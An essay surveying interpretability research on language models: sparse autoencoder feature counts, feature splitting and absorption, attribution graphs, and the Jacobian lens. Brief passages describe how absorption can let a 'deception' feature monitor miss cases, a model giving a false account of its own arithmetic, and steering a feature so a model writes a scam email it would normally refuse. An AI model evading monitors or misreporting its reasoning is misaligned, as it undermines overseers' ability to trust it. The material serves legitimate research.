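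The hypothetical team could try this with its thirty components. Suppose these reproduce 60% of the variation in how the model closes quotation marks. The team could lower its threshold and add weaker components of the same kind. If the figure climbs steadily towards 100%, the team had missed more components of a kind it already knew about. If it levels off at 65%, the team has some reason to look for another kind of mechanism. The evidence would be stronger if disabling the suspected mechanism made the old account fit better, as it did in the mutant worms. Levelling off alone isn't conclusive, because the team may have misdescribed how the components interact.

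It also helps to have a theory that can accommodate the result. Fisher's model did this for height, and the idea that odours correspond to combinations of receptors did it for smell. But a field can get used to a surprising finding too easily, so familiarity with it is not evidence that nothing is missing. In the 1990s, biologists regarded *lin-4* as a curiosity of worms, which made it easier to ignore. The human gene count likewise seemed settled while researchers were finding more and more of the genes that the contest had excluded.

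In both cases of a missing layer, the older accounts of particular mechanisms largely survived. Synapses do carry signals, and proteins do regulate genes. Biologists had to give up the belief that these mechanisms explained nearly everything, along with the predictions that relied on it. This is somewhat more encouraging than Stanford's argument about unconceived alternatives, in which the overlooked idea replaces the accepted one. But it offers little reassurance to anyone who needs a complete account, such as someone trying to rule out a particular behaviour.

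### Cases chosen with hindsight

Six famous episodes show what can happen, but not how often. They are famous partly because they turned out to matter, and each is easy to classify only because we know what happened next. Someone making the same comparison in 1996 would have classed *lin-4* as a minor curiosity.

The selection also leaves out surprising findings that turned out to be wrong. In 2010, for example, researchers reported a bacterium that seemed able to build arsenic into its DNA in place of phosphorus. Other laboratories could not confirm this, and *Science* retracted the paper in 2025. The selection omits the many studies that found roughly what researchers expected, too. We therefore can't conclude that a third of all surprises reveal a missing layer because two of these six did.

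We are also unsure what people expected in most of these cases, because we know it mainly from what they wrote or said after the result. The gene count is the exception, since the bets were in a notebook before anyone knew the answer. Rowen, the winner, has explained that sequencing one enormous gene suggested that genes were larger, and therefore fewer, than people thought. That was a good argument, but with more than 460 bets, somebody was likely to come close whatever their reasoning. Roest-Crollius's low estimate is better evidence of understanding, because he had published both the number and the method three years before the contest ended.

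## Language-model findings that were larger than expected

Estimates of the number of features in a language model have mostly gone up, unlike estimates of the number of human genes, which fell for years. In 2023, researchers published a list of about four thousand features from a tiny model. Within a year they had listed millions from a commercial model, and one of the researchers thought the true number was at least a hundred times larger.

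Unlike the number of genes in a genome, the number of entries in a sparse autoencoder's list of features is chosen before training by whoever trains it. A list with 34 million entries therefore doesn't show that a model has 34 million features. The researchers did find that longer lists kept producing more meaningful features, and that even the longest lacked features for many things the model clearly knew. They published no forecasts, so it is hard to say how far the results exceeded their expectations.

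### From thousands to millions

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose the simplest model that was not already understood, a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features and focused on one with 4,096. Of these features, 168 were never active in 100 million examples, and another 292 were active less than once in a million.

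One of the researchers scored a sample of neurons and features for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't guess what it stood for. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

To measure how much of the layer the list of features captured, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This worsened the model's predictions by 21% as much as removing the layer's contribution altogether, so the features recovered 79% of that contribution. An autoencoder with 32 times as many features recovered 94.5%. The team warned against reading too much into such percentages, because each further gain may require many more features than the last.

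Some of the detail was unexpected. One list had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. Another had three features for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. One responded to letters and another to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings it responded to and found readable text.

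It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) tried it, using lists of three lengths, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then offering to customers.

| Length of list | Entries never active | Active features | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
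| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

Fewer than 300 features were active at a time on average, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance. A feature was counted as "never active" if it was inactive throughout a sample of ten million words and word fragments. A feature for something that occurs once in ten million would have a 37% chance of being missed, so even the number of active features depends on the size of the sample.

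### Concepts without a feature

Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, and dozens of streets in many of them. But the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their longest list of features.

They then checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. The more often a concept's name appeared in the training text, the more likely it was to have a feature. For all three lists of features, the chance of finding one passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of active features. With 12 million active features, that is a little less than once in 12 million words. By this rule, a list would need about a billion active features to include one for something mentioned once in a billion words.

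Making such a list would take an enormous amount of computation. The computation needed to train an autoencoder grows with the length of its list multiplied by the amount of training. If a list a hundred times as long also needs a hundred times as much text, so that each rare concept appears often enough, training takes ten thousand times as much computation. The team thought it had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than the full set, and that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more computation than training Claude 3 Sonnet had.

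In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, a co-author of both studies, roughly estimated the shortfall. The longest list, which he put at 13 million features, included some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah assumed each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, which suggested that the model had at least a hundred times as many features as the list, or more than a billion. He thought most of a model's features might be so rare that researchers could not identify them without a major breakthrough, and compared them to dark matter, which astronomers know only by its effects. He also noted that rare features matter less because they are seldom used.

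Readers were meant to treat the update like remarks at a lab meeting. The estimate's obvious weakness is its assumption that everything a model knows about has its own feature. Templeton and colleagues pointed out that a model could represent New York City by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York state. Like smell receptors, features can form many combinations, and just 1,000 of them can make 166 million different groups of three. The model may represent the missing boroughs this way too. If coffee shops don't have their own features, the model's knowledge of them doesn't show that the list of features is incomplete.

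*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that short lists leave things out. The researchers added features from a longer list to a shorter one. If a feature improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the shorter list lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, the shorter list already represented that information, and adding the feature counted it twice. They tried this on GPT-2, with lists from 768 to 98,304 entries, and on Google's Gemma 2, and found many features of both kinds. Longer lists therefore contain new information, but less than their extra length suggests.

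### What longer lists fail to explain

If only rare features were missing, longer lists should steadily reduce the error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Joshua Engels, Logan Smith and Max Tegmark tested this on Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They looked for the linear formula that best predicted each autoencoder's error from the original activations. Depending on the model, layer and autoencoder, the formula predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error. A second formula, for the size of the error alone, predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in size.

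The researchers divided the error into three parts:

- **absent features**, which a longer list would eventually learn
- **linear error**, which a linear formula can predict but which they expect to remain even with very long lists
- **nonlinear error**, which the formula can't predict

In the middle layers of two Gemma models, longer lists of features reduced the predictable error but left the nonlinear error about the same, as long as the number of features active at once stayed fixed. Suppose an autoencoder leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and half of that is nonlinear. A much longer list might cut the total to 22%, but 15 points of that would still be nonlinear, so no list, however long, would bring the total below 15%.

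More genetic variants of the same kind closed most of the gap for human height. In language models, longer lists of features close part of the gap, but then progress seems to level off. This is some reason to suspect that the activations contain something other than a sum of a few features. But the pattern is clear only in the middle layers. In some other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as the lists grew. It also fell when more features could be active at once, though the resulting explanations have more parts.

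Other differences between the two kinds of error were small. Engels and his co-authors trained new autoencoders on each kind separately. These left 54% of the linear error and 59% of the nonlinear error unexplained, and the features from the nonlinear error were slightly harder to describe. The nonlinear error still affects the model's predictions. Adding either kind of error back to the reconstruction improved the predictions roughly in proportion to that error's size.

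The team tried two ways to reduce the error. A more thorough search for the best features to activate cut the unexplained variance by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part of the error hardly changed. Using autoencoders from earlier parts of the model, they explained up to about 10% of the total error.

### Why a predictable error is still unexplained

In one sense, the whole error is predictable. An autoencoder always gives the same output for the same activations, so anyone who has the autoencoder and the activations can calculate the error exactly by subtracting the output from the activations. The surprise was that such a simple formula could predict so much of the error.

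This is good news for two reasons. First, it suggests that the autoencoder misses whole regions of the space of possible activations, and researchers can look there. The team proposed adding a small component to handle those regions, one that isn't limited to using a few features at a time. Second, researchers can plan around the error. Autoencoders with long lists of features mostly do badly on the same words as those with short lists, so researchers can use a small autoencoder to predict where a large one will do badly.

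But the formula only turns one list of thousands of numbers into another. It doesn't show what any of the numbers stand for or what the model does with them, so the predictable error is still a gap in understanding, though a well-specified one in Merton's sense. For example, if the missing part of the activations held the model's plan to end a sentence with a rhyme, someone could predict that part perfectly without learning that there was a plan.

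### When one feature becomes several

In the table for Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature becomes two and then eleven, an example of the feature splitting that Williams and colleagues discussed. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines feature splitting as a case where several narrower features together respond to nearly the same inputs as a broad one, with almost no overlap among the narrower features.

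Bricken and colleagues had a hopeful explanation for this. They conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features", which an autoencoder with an unlimited list would find. Shorter lists would then summarize the same set, like a map at a smaller scale, so the exact length wouldn't matter much.

Leask and colleagues found evidence against this. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder could describe any coloured shape with six features, using two at a time, or with nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", using one at a time. Training rewards autoencoders for using few features at a time, so with enough room it can favour the nine, although they add nothing new. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, 30 features could become 1,000.

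Leask and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training a second autoencoder on the features of the first. The second autoencoder broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that the choice of list length is subjective and should depend on the task. They weren't sure whether a correct set of basic units exists.

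### When a feature has holes

Feature splitting leaves the same inputs covered, but in another effect, feature absorption, a feature fails to respond to some of the inputs it seems to represent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature in Gemma 2 that seemed to respond to words starting with S. It responded to most of them but not to "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature also carried the information that the word starts with S. Switching it off disrupted the model's ability to give the word's first letter, but this effect largely disappeared once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" part of the feature.

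The same reward for using few features causes this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" each have strength 1 and point in perpendicular directions. If an autoencoder penalises the total strength of its features, the penalty for activating both on the word "short" is 1 + 1 = 2. The autoencoder can instead use one feature that points midway between the two directions, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. As long as the "starts with S" feature is inactive, the reconstruction is equally accurate and the penalty is lower.

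Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data containing four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then made one feature, present in 5% of inputs, occur only alongside another, present in 25%. The autoencoder's unit for the more general feature now failed to activate whenever the specific one was present. This lowers the average penalty for the two features from 0.30 to about 0.27.

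Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds published by other researchers. It was worse in autoencoders that had more features in total or used fewer at a time. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to 95% of words starting with S but misses an arbitrary 5%. They also found that absorption is often partial, meaning the general feature responds weakly instead of not at all.

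A feature can fail as an alarm when a more specific feature absorbs part of it. Suppose a company monitors a model's "deception" feature, but a longer list of features also includes one for tax fraud that has absorbed the general one in those cases. The alarm would stay silent for tax fraud, and testing it on a thousand other kinds of deception wouldn't reveal the problem. The company could solve this by monitoring both features, but only if it knew that the tax fraud feature mattered.

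Because of both effects, the number of features depends on the tool used to find them. A longer list may contain new concepts, finer divisions of old ones, or new combinations of them. If the count rises from 1 million to 12 million, the model's known contents have grown by an unknown amount, probably much less than twelvefold.

### Smaller errors in 2026

In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed splitting and absorption among the known problems with autoencoders. The same month, Delisle and Tan reported a way to reduce autoencoder error in models where one direction dominates the activations. They removed that direction, trained an autoencoder on what was left, and then added the direction back.

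In Qwen-2.5-7B, this change cut the error outside the dominant direction by 33.9%, which would lower the unexplained share of variance there from 33% to about 22%. Across the models tested, standard autoencoders had left between 12% and 33% of this variance unexplained. The change reduced the error by only 0.8 to 4.9% in the other models, so in most models nearly all of the gap remains.

Delisle and Tan also found an extreme case in which the number of features depended on the tool, even though the model stayed the same. In GPT-2, a standard autoencoder typically used about 65 features to reconstruct the dominant direction, and the set differed from run to run. When they initialized one feature to point in that direction, the typical number fell to one. When they instead penalized the size of the entries, the number of features partly aligned with the direction rose to 1,307.

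### Four beliefs after the larger counts

The discoveries of 2023 and 2024 gave researchers good reason to be more confident that models contain meaningful features and that autoencoders can find some of them. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature for errors in computer code. When researchers forced it to be strongly active, the model reported an error in code that had none. When they pushed it far in the other direction on code with a real error, the model gave the output that the corrected code would have produced. These results would be hard to explain if the feature had nothing to do with errors.

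Confidence in exact descriptions of features should have fallen. The description "responds to words starting with S" was a reasonable summary of the examples people had looked at, but it was false as a general rule. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, so similar descriptions of other general features probably have undiscovered exceptions.

Researchers now have more reason to trust autoencoders to find features, but less reason to trust them to find all of them. The method passed a serious test when it worked on a commercial model after working on a one-layer one. But the pressure to use few features, which makes the lists readable, also causes absorption, so more computing power would not simply remove the problem.

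Coverage is the hardest to judge. If Olah's estimate is right, the longest list for Claude 3 Sonnet contained at most 1% of the model's features, yet it explained at least 65% of the variance in one layer. Both figures could be accurate, because common features explain most of the variance. The longer lists included rarer concepts, so actual coverage of that layer almost certainly rose. Whether estimated coverage rose depends on how many features people had expected, and Templeton and colleagues said they had no estimate of the total. Anyone who had expected only a few million features in total should have sharply lowered their estimate of coverage.

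Researchers became better at changing what a model does, since they could now strengthen or suppress millions of features and often get the effect they expected. For instance, strengthening a feature for scam emails made Claude 3 Sonnet write one, which it would normally have refused to do. Researchers improved much less at ruling out that a model is representing a concept. An active feature can be good evidence that the concept is represented, but an inactive one is weak evidence that it isn't, because the feature may fail to activate on some examples of the concept, or the concept may be in the part of the activations that the autoencoder can't reproduce.

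## Language-model findings that were stranger than expected

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. Two Anthropic studies, from 2025 and 2026, looked for the steps in between. One found that a model chose the rhyme for a line of verse before writing the line's first word. The other found that a small part of a model's activations has far more influence than the rest on what the model can report and how it answers multi-step questions.

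### Tracing a single answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The paper's main tool was the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps between one prompt and one output. The graph's nodes are features, and its arrows show how strongly each feature raises or lowers the activity of others.

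*Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method, which starts with a more readable stand-in for the model. The stand-in replaces the model's artificial neurons with features (30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku). It doesn't match the original exactly, so the graph includes "error nodes" that represent the differences and that nobody can interpret. The stand-in also copies the original's attention patterns, which determine where each attention head gets its information, so the graph can't explain those patterns. The researchers then delete the nodes and arrows that matter least and group similar features by hand.

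The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which the researchers test by changing features in that model. For example, Claude correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which helped activate features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

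### A rhyme chosen in advance

The team gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that produces one word at a time could improvise until the end of the line, then pick a word that rhymes and makes sense. The team set out to show that Claude did not plan ahead, but the graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began.

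When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. When they also added a "green" feature from another poem, the line ended in "green". The same change had no effect at any other position. They added "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the added word 70% of the time. These results would be hard to explain if the features were only a by-product of the model's processing.

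However, the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. In the others, the model may have improvised its rhymes, or the stand-in may have lacked features for the planned words. So we know that the model sometimes plans its rhymes, but not how often.

The team had considered the possibility that the model planned ahead and thought it unlikely. Other researchers had already reported signs of planning in language models, so the result would have surprised some people less. But the mistaken expectation matters beyond poetry, because someone who assumes that a model trained to predict the next word has no plans beyond that word will make wrong guesses about much of what it does. The team expected the opposite result, which makes wishful thinking somewhat less likely, but the interventions are much better evidence of planning.

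### Two routes to 95

To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two routes at once. One route estimates the size of the answer. Its features for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60" activate a feature for sums near 92. The other route uses features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 to work out that the last digit is 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. Researchers identified these features by recording when each one was active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

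The model adds by combining a rough estimate with the sums of single digits, which it seems to have memorised. Someone guessing its method in advance might have listed only two possibilities, that it had memorised the full answers or that it added and carried digits as children learn to do at school. In this respect, the addition result is closer to an unconceived alternative than the rhyme result is.

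When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same addition features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to add through a separate process. A model's explanation can therefore be fluent and mathematically valid without describing what the model did.

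The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in text that wasn't about arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped to predict that a measurement starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It also helped to predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Explaining one small part of a model can therefore help to explain several behaviours, so coverage is higher than one would estimate by counting parts.

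### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so the method explained much less than a quarter of the model's processing. If, hypothetically, each success explained a tenth of the processing behind its answer, the method would have explained about 2.5% of the processing across all the prompts.

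The team also judged that it could not have guessed these mechanisms in advance, but called this judgement subjective because it had not recorded its hypotheses beforehand or made a blind comparison. Its most consistent finding was the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers. Nearly every prompt involved several parallel routes, some cooperating and some competing.

This limits what anyone can conclude when the method finds nothing wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains some dangerous mechanism, and the method would have a 25% chance of revealing it. If the method finds nothing, the probability of danger falls only to

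0.1 × 0.75 / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) = 7.7%

The researchers likewise say that finding no problem would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, an Anthropic team with some of the same members published a study of what a model is in a position to say. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for patterns in its activations that make it more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, works as follows:

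1. Take an activation at one layer and one position in a text, and work out how a tiny change to each of its numbers would affect each number in the final layer, at that position and every later one. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian.
2. Average the tables over many positions in a thousand varied texts.
3. Multiply a new activation by the average table. This gives a rough forecast of its effect on the final layer.
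4. Apply the model's own output step, which turns a final-layer activation into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary.

In symbols, let *h*(ℓ, *t*) be the activation at layer ℓ and position *t*. The average table for that layer is

*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*), over texts and positions with *t*′ ≥ *t*

and the reading for an activation *h* is

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* × norm(*J*(ℓ) × *h*))

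Here "norm" rescales the activations, *W* is the model's table for converting them into word scores, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers usually read only the few most probable words.

The averaging matters because a pattern can promote a word for reasons specific to one text. Suppose a pattern raises the score of "Paris" by 3 in a text about capitals and by 0 in nine other texts, but raises "France" by 1 in all ten. The pattern seems to stand for Paris in the text about capitals, but on average it raises "Paris" by 0.3 and "France" by 1, so the lens associates it with France.

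The logit lens, an older tool than the Jacobian lens, applies the model's output step directly to an activation, as if every layer represented information the same way as the last one. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the two on a small 34-layer Google model, using a sentence about "the animal that spins webs". The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26.

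The lens gives each word its own direction in the space of possible activations, called a word vector here. There are more words than numbers in an activation, so if any combination of word vectors were allowed, they might reproduce every activation. The team therefore defines J-space as the set of activations that a few word vectors can make up:

*c*₁*v*₁ + *c*₂*v*₂ + … + *c*ₖ*v*ₖ, with no *c* below zero and *k* usually at most 25

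The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in this set, and the rest lies outside J-space. The limit on *k* is partly a choice, so the boundary is not sharp.

### Swapping one concept for another

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal without naming it. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors and left the rest of the activation alone, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the unspoken concept produced the answer that fit the new one 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

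Swapping the concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept to work out the answer. If the "ant" vector simply contained some "6", both swaps should work at the same depth.

These swaps show that J-space matters, but not that it matters more than the rest of the activation. To compare the two, Gurnee and colleagues found each concept's direction without the lens. For instance, they recorded the activation after the request "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into parts inside and outside J-space and swapped each part separately.

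| What the researchers swapped | Model names the new item | Model gives the answer that fits the new concept |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Part outside J-space | 5% | 28% |
| Part outside, with J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The middle column comes from a test in which the model thinks of something, such as a sport, and then names it. A swap counted as a success if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs. The last column comes from 90 two-step questions, where the new answer had to be the most likely output. The bottom row suggests that most of the outside part's small effect came from later layers recomputing the concept and writing it into J-space.

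The naming results are less surprising than the reasoning results. The lens selects patterns for their effect on the model's words, so they could be expected to affect what the model names. The method does not guarantee that the same patterns will also carry a reasoning step the model never states, and Gurnee and colleagues were surprised that these patterns did.

Another test used the same swap for several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap made the correct new answer the most likely output in only 76 (40%). Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101 (53%). Swaps between number words worked least often, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside J-space or because the lens has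 the wrong directions for them.

### What survives without J-space

Some information affects the model's output without passing through J-space. The team showed the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" vector for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about equally often for all these tasks, so its appearance didn't show whether the model was using it.

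In another experiment, the model continued a text with lines of about the same length. It broke its own lines in the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties made no difference. When the team asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently has the information in both cases but makes it available in J-space only when the task calls for it.

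The researchers also suppressed J-space more generally. At each position, they removed the ten most active word vectors across a band of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage barely changed. Translations, summaries and sonnets became much worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems fell less if the model could write out its working, presumably because it could then refer back to the intermediate results.

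Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes removing ten word vectors as deleting J-space "entirely". That is too strong, because about 25 are typically active at once. Some of the tasks the model could still do may have relied on the remaining vectors.

### Less than a tenth of the variance

The study reports two small percentages that are easy to confuse, but neither can be calculated from the other. The first is for whole activations, which include everything the model represents at a given moment. In the middle layers, J-space explains at most about 10% of the variance in these activations beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. The second is for vectors that each represent a single concept. A median of 6 to 7% of such a vector's variance lies inside J-space, so about 93% of the model's representation of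 a concept such as soccer typically lies outside.

The *J-Space* explainer warns that the 10% figure is not a share of the model's dimensions, and that variance does not measure an amount of information. Variance also doesn't measure importance. Suppose an activation has just two numbers. One tracks grammar and is either −10 or 10, and the other tracks the country under discussion and is either −1 or 1. If each number takes its two values equally often, the variances are 100 and 1, so the country accounts for about 1% of the total. But if someone asks for the country's capital, the answer depends only on the second number.

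Later layers can also amplify a small signal. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the next block of neurons responds to each direction, and in the middle layers the response to word vectors was roughly ten times the response to random directions. Variance grows with the square of size, so a tenfold increase multiplies it by 100. If a signal with 6.5% of the variance were amplified tenfold and the rest stayed the same, its share would rise to

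6.5 / (6.5 + 0.935) = 87%

Real layers are more complicated than this, but the example shows how a small component could dominate what happens next.

The part outside J-space could matter just as much for other tasks. Sparse autoencoder features that don't align with J-space mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping, such as tracking position in a text, and the model needs those to write fluently. But nobody can fully explain what the remaining 90% or more does. Swapping the outside part of a concept vector rarely changed what the model named and had a limited effect on two-step answers, but the researchers did not test it on everything else a model can do.

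### How many ideas fit

Estimates of how much J-space can hold fell when the researchers changed what they counted. About 25 word vectors are active at a typical position in the middle layers, but several of them may belong to one idea. So the researchers had the model read lists of 80 words and counted a word as present if it was among the lens's top 25 at any middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at a time, and one or two at any single layer. When the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list was present after the first few, including animals the model had not yet read. The model was apparently representing the category, which appeared in the lens as dozens of separate words.

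This matters for the comparison with the brain that gave the paper its title. According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's specialised processes work separately and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious, meaning available for speech and reasoning, when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache first thought 25 concepts was a lot compared with the three or four items in most estimates of human working memory. After seeing the list experiments, they revised the figure to one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total.

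Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory, so they are well placed to judge the resemblance but also have a stake in it. They call the finding a landmark in consciousness research, but point out several differences. J-space is a set of directions in units that also do other work, whereas their theory predicts specialised neurons. For each word, information passes through the model's layers in one direction, without the loops that sustain a thought in the brain. They also wanted more evidence of "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace.

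Gurnee and colleagues responded by testing ambiguous inputs. They blended the numbers that represent two countries and gradually changed the proportions. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. In layers from a little over a third of the way through the model, it switched abruptly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. Dehaene and Naccache take this as support for a workspace with limited capacity, though they still don't consider ignition fully demonstrated.

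They also suggested adapting tests that the theory had inspired for human subjects. In one adaptation, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, suppressing J-space impaired the model's prediction of the last word when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent. Lakatos would have counted this in the theory's favour, since the theory led to a new prediction that came true.

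### Limits and replications

Gurnee and colleagues list several limits of the lens. It has vectors only for single words and word fragments, so "prompt injection" appears as two unrelated entries, and a concept without a short name may not appear at all. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Some readings make no sense to the researchers, who haven't measured how often this happens. In roughly the first third of the model, the lens shows mostly noise, and they don't know whether J-space is empty there or the lens fails. They also don't know what causes a concept to enter J-space, or how to predict which tasks will need it.

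Anthropic also asked Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, for a public review. Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports that the core claims replicated on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. This is valuable because it comes from another laboratory and tests another company's model, although the method was the same. Nanda is convinced that models store intermediate results in some kind of working memory and that the lens gives useful access to it, but is less sure of the details. For example, on some Qwen questions, swapping the unspoken concept worked about as well as swapping the answer, so the evidence that the concept comes first may not hold for every question or model.

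The result was less surprising to Nanda, who had already suspected that such a memory existed because a model that calculates (3 + 4) × 2 has to keep the 7 somewhere. Nanda also distinguishes variables from algorithms. The lens can show that a model has stored 7, but not how it added 3 and 4. Attribution graphs are meant to show how a model computes something, though they often fail.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a less favourable test by a self-described beginner. The Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the model's next word in all 11 layers tested on the smallest version of GPT-2, and in 22 of 23 on the next size up. It was also worse at predicting words further ahead, which is a bigger problem for the idea behind the lens.

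The GPT-2 result is weak evidence against the main claims. Gurnee and colleagues also found that their lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the next word through most of the model. They designed it to find unspoken concepts, which the GPT-2 test didn't look for. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on it. But the result is a reason not to assume that every language model has a J-space the lens can read. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how J-space depends on a model's size.

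### Beliefs that moved in opposite directions

Both studies support specific explanations of model behavior and weaken the general view that such models only ever work out the next word. It is now much more likely that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the line, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the concept "spider" without writing the word when it answers a question about legs. The evidence that a small, influential part of the activations exists is stronger than the evidence for its exact boundary, because the lens only approximates that part.

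The team behind attribution graphs tested its best examples by changing the original model, so a graph that passes such a test deserves more confidence than before. But a researcher who picks a new prompt should still expect an unsatisfying result about three times out of four. The Jacobian lens takes fewer resources and is easier to apply, but its findings suggest that feature lists had left out something important. Even a complete list of a model's features wouldn't by itself show which ones the model can report or use in reasoning. Some earlier researchers had seen part of this when they used the logit lens to redirect answers to two-step questions.

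How much of a model the J-space findings explain depends on how we measure it. J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in a layer's activity, and naming the words in it only partly explains that tenth. The findings cover a larger share of the kinds of task models do, since researchers can now say something about how models handle many questions that need an unspoken step. Someone who had assumed that a model could report most of its own processing should lower their estimate of how much those reports could ever reveal. A model's false account of how it added 36 and 59 was already evidence for lowering it.

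People clearly got better at changing a model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if models reason with patterns tied to what they might say, then training a model on what it would say if interrupted should change how it acts when nobody interrupts. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write short reflections on honesty and other principles when asked to pause mid-task. They then tested it, without asking for reflection, on reports about software bugs that an AI agent had fabricated. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the fabrication as real. Removing the word vectors for ethical terms that the training had strengthened brought the score back to 0.22, but left the untrained model's score unchanged. The team had predicted an effect it had not directly trained for and found much of the mechanism behind it.

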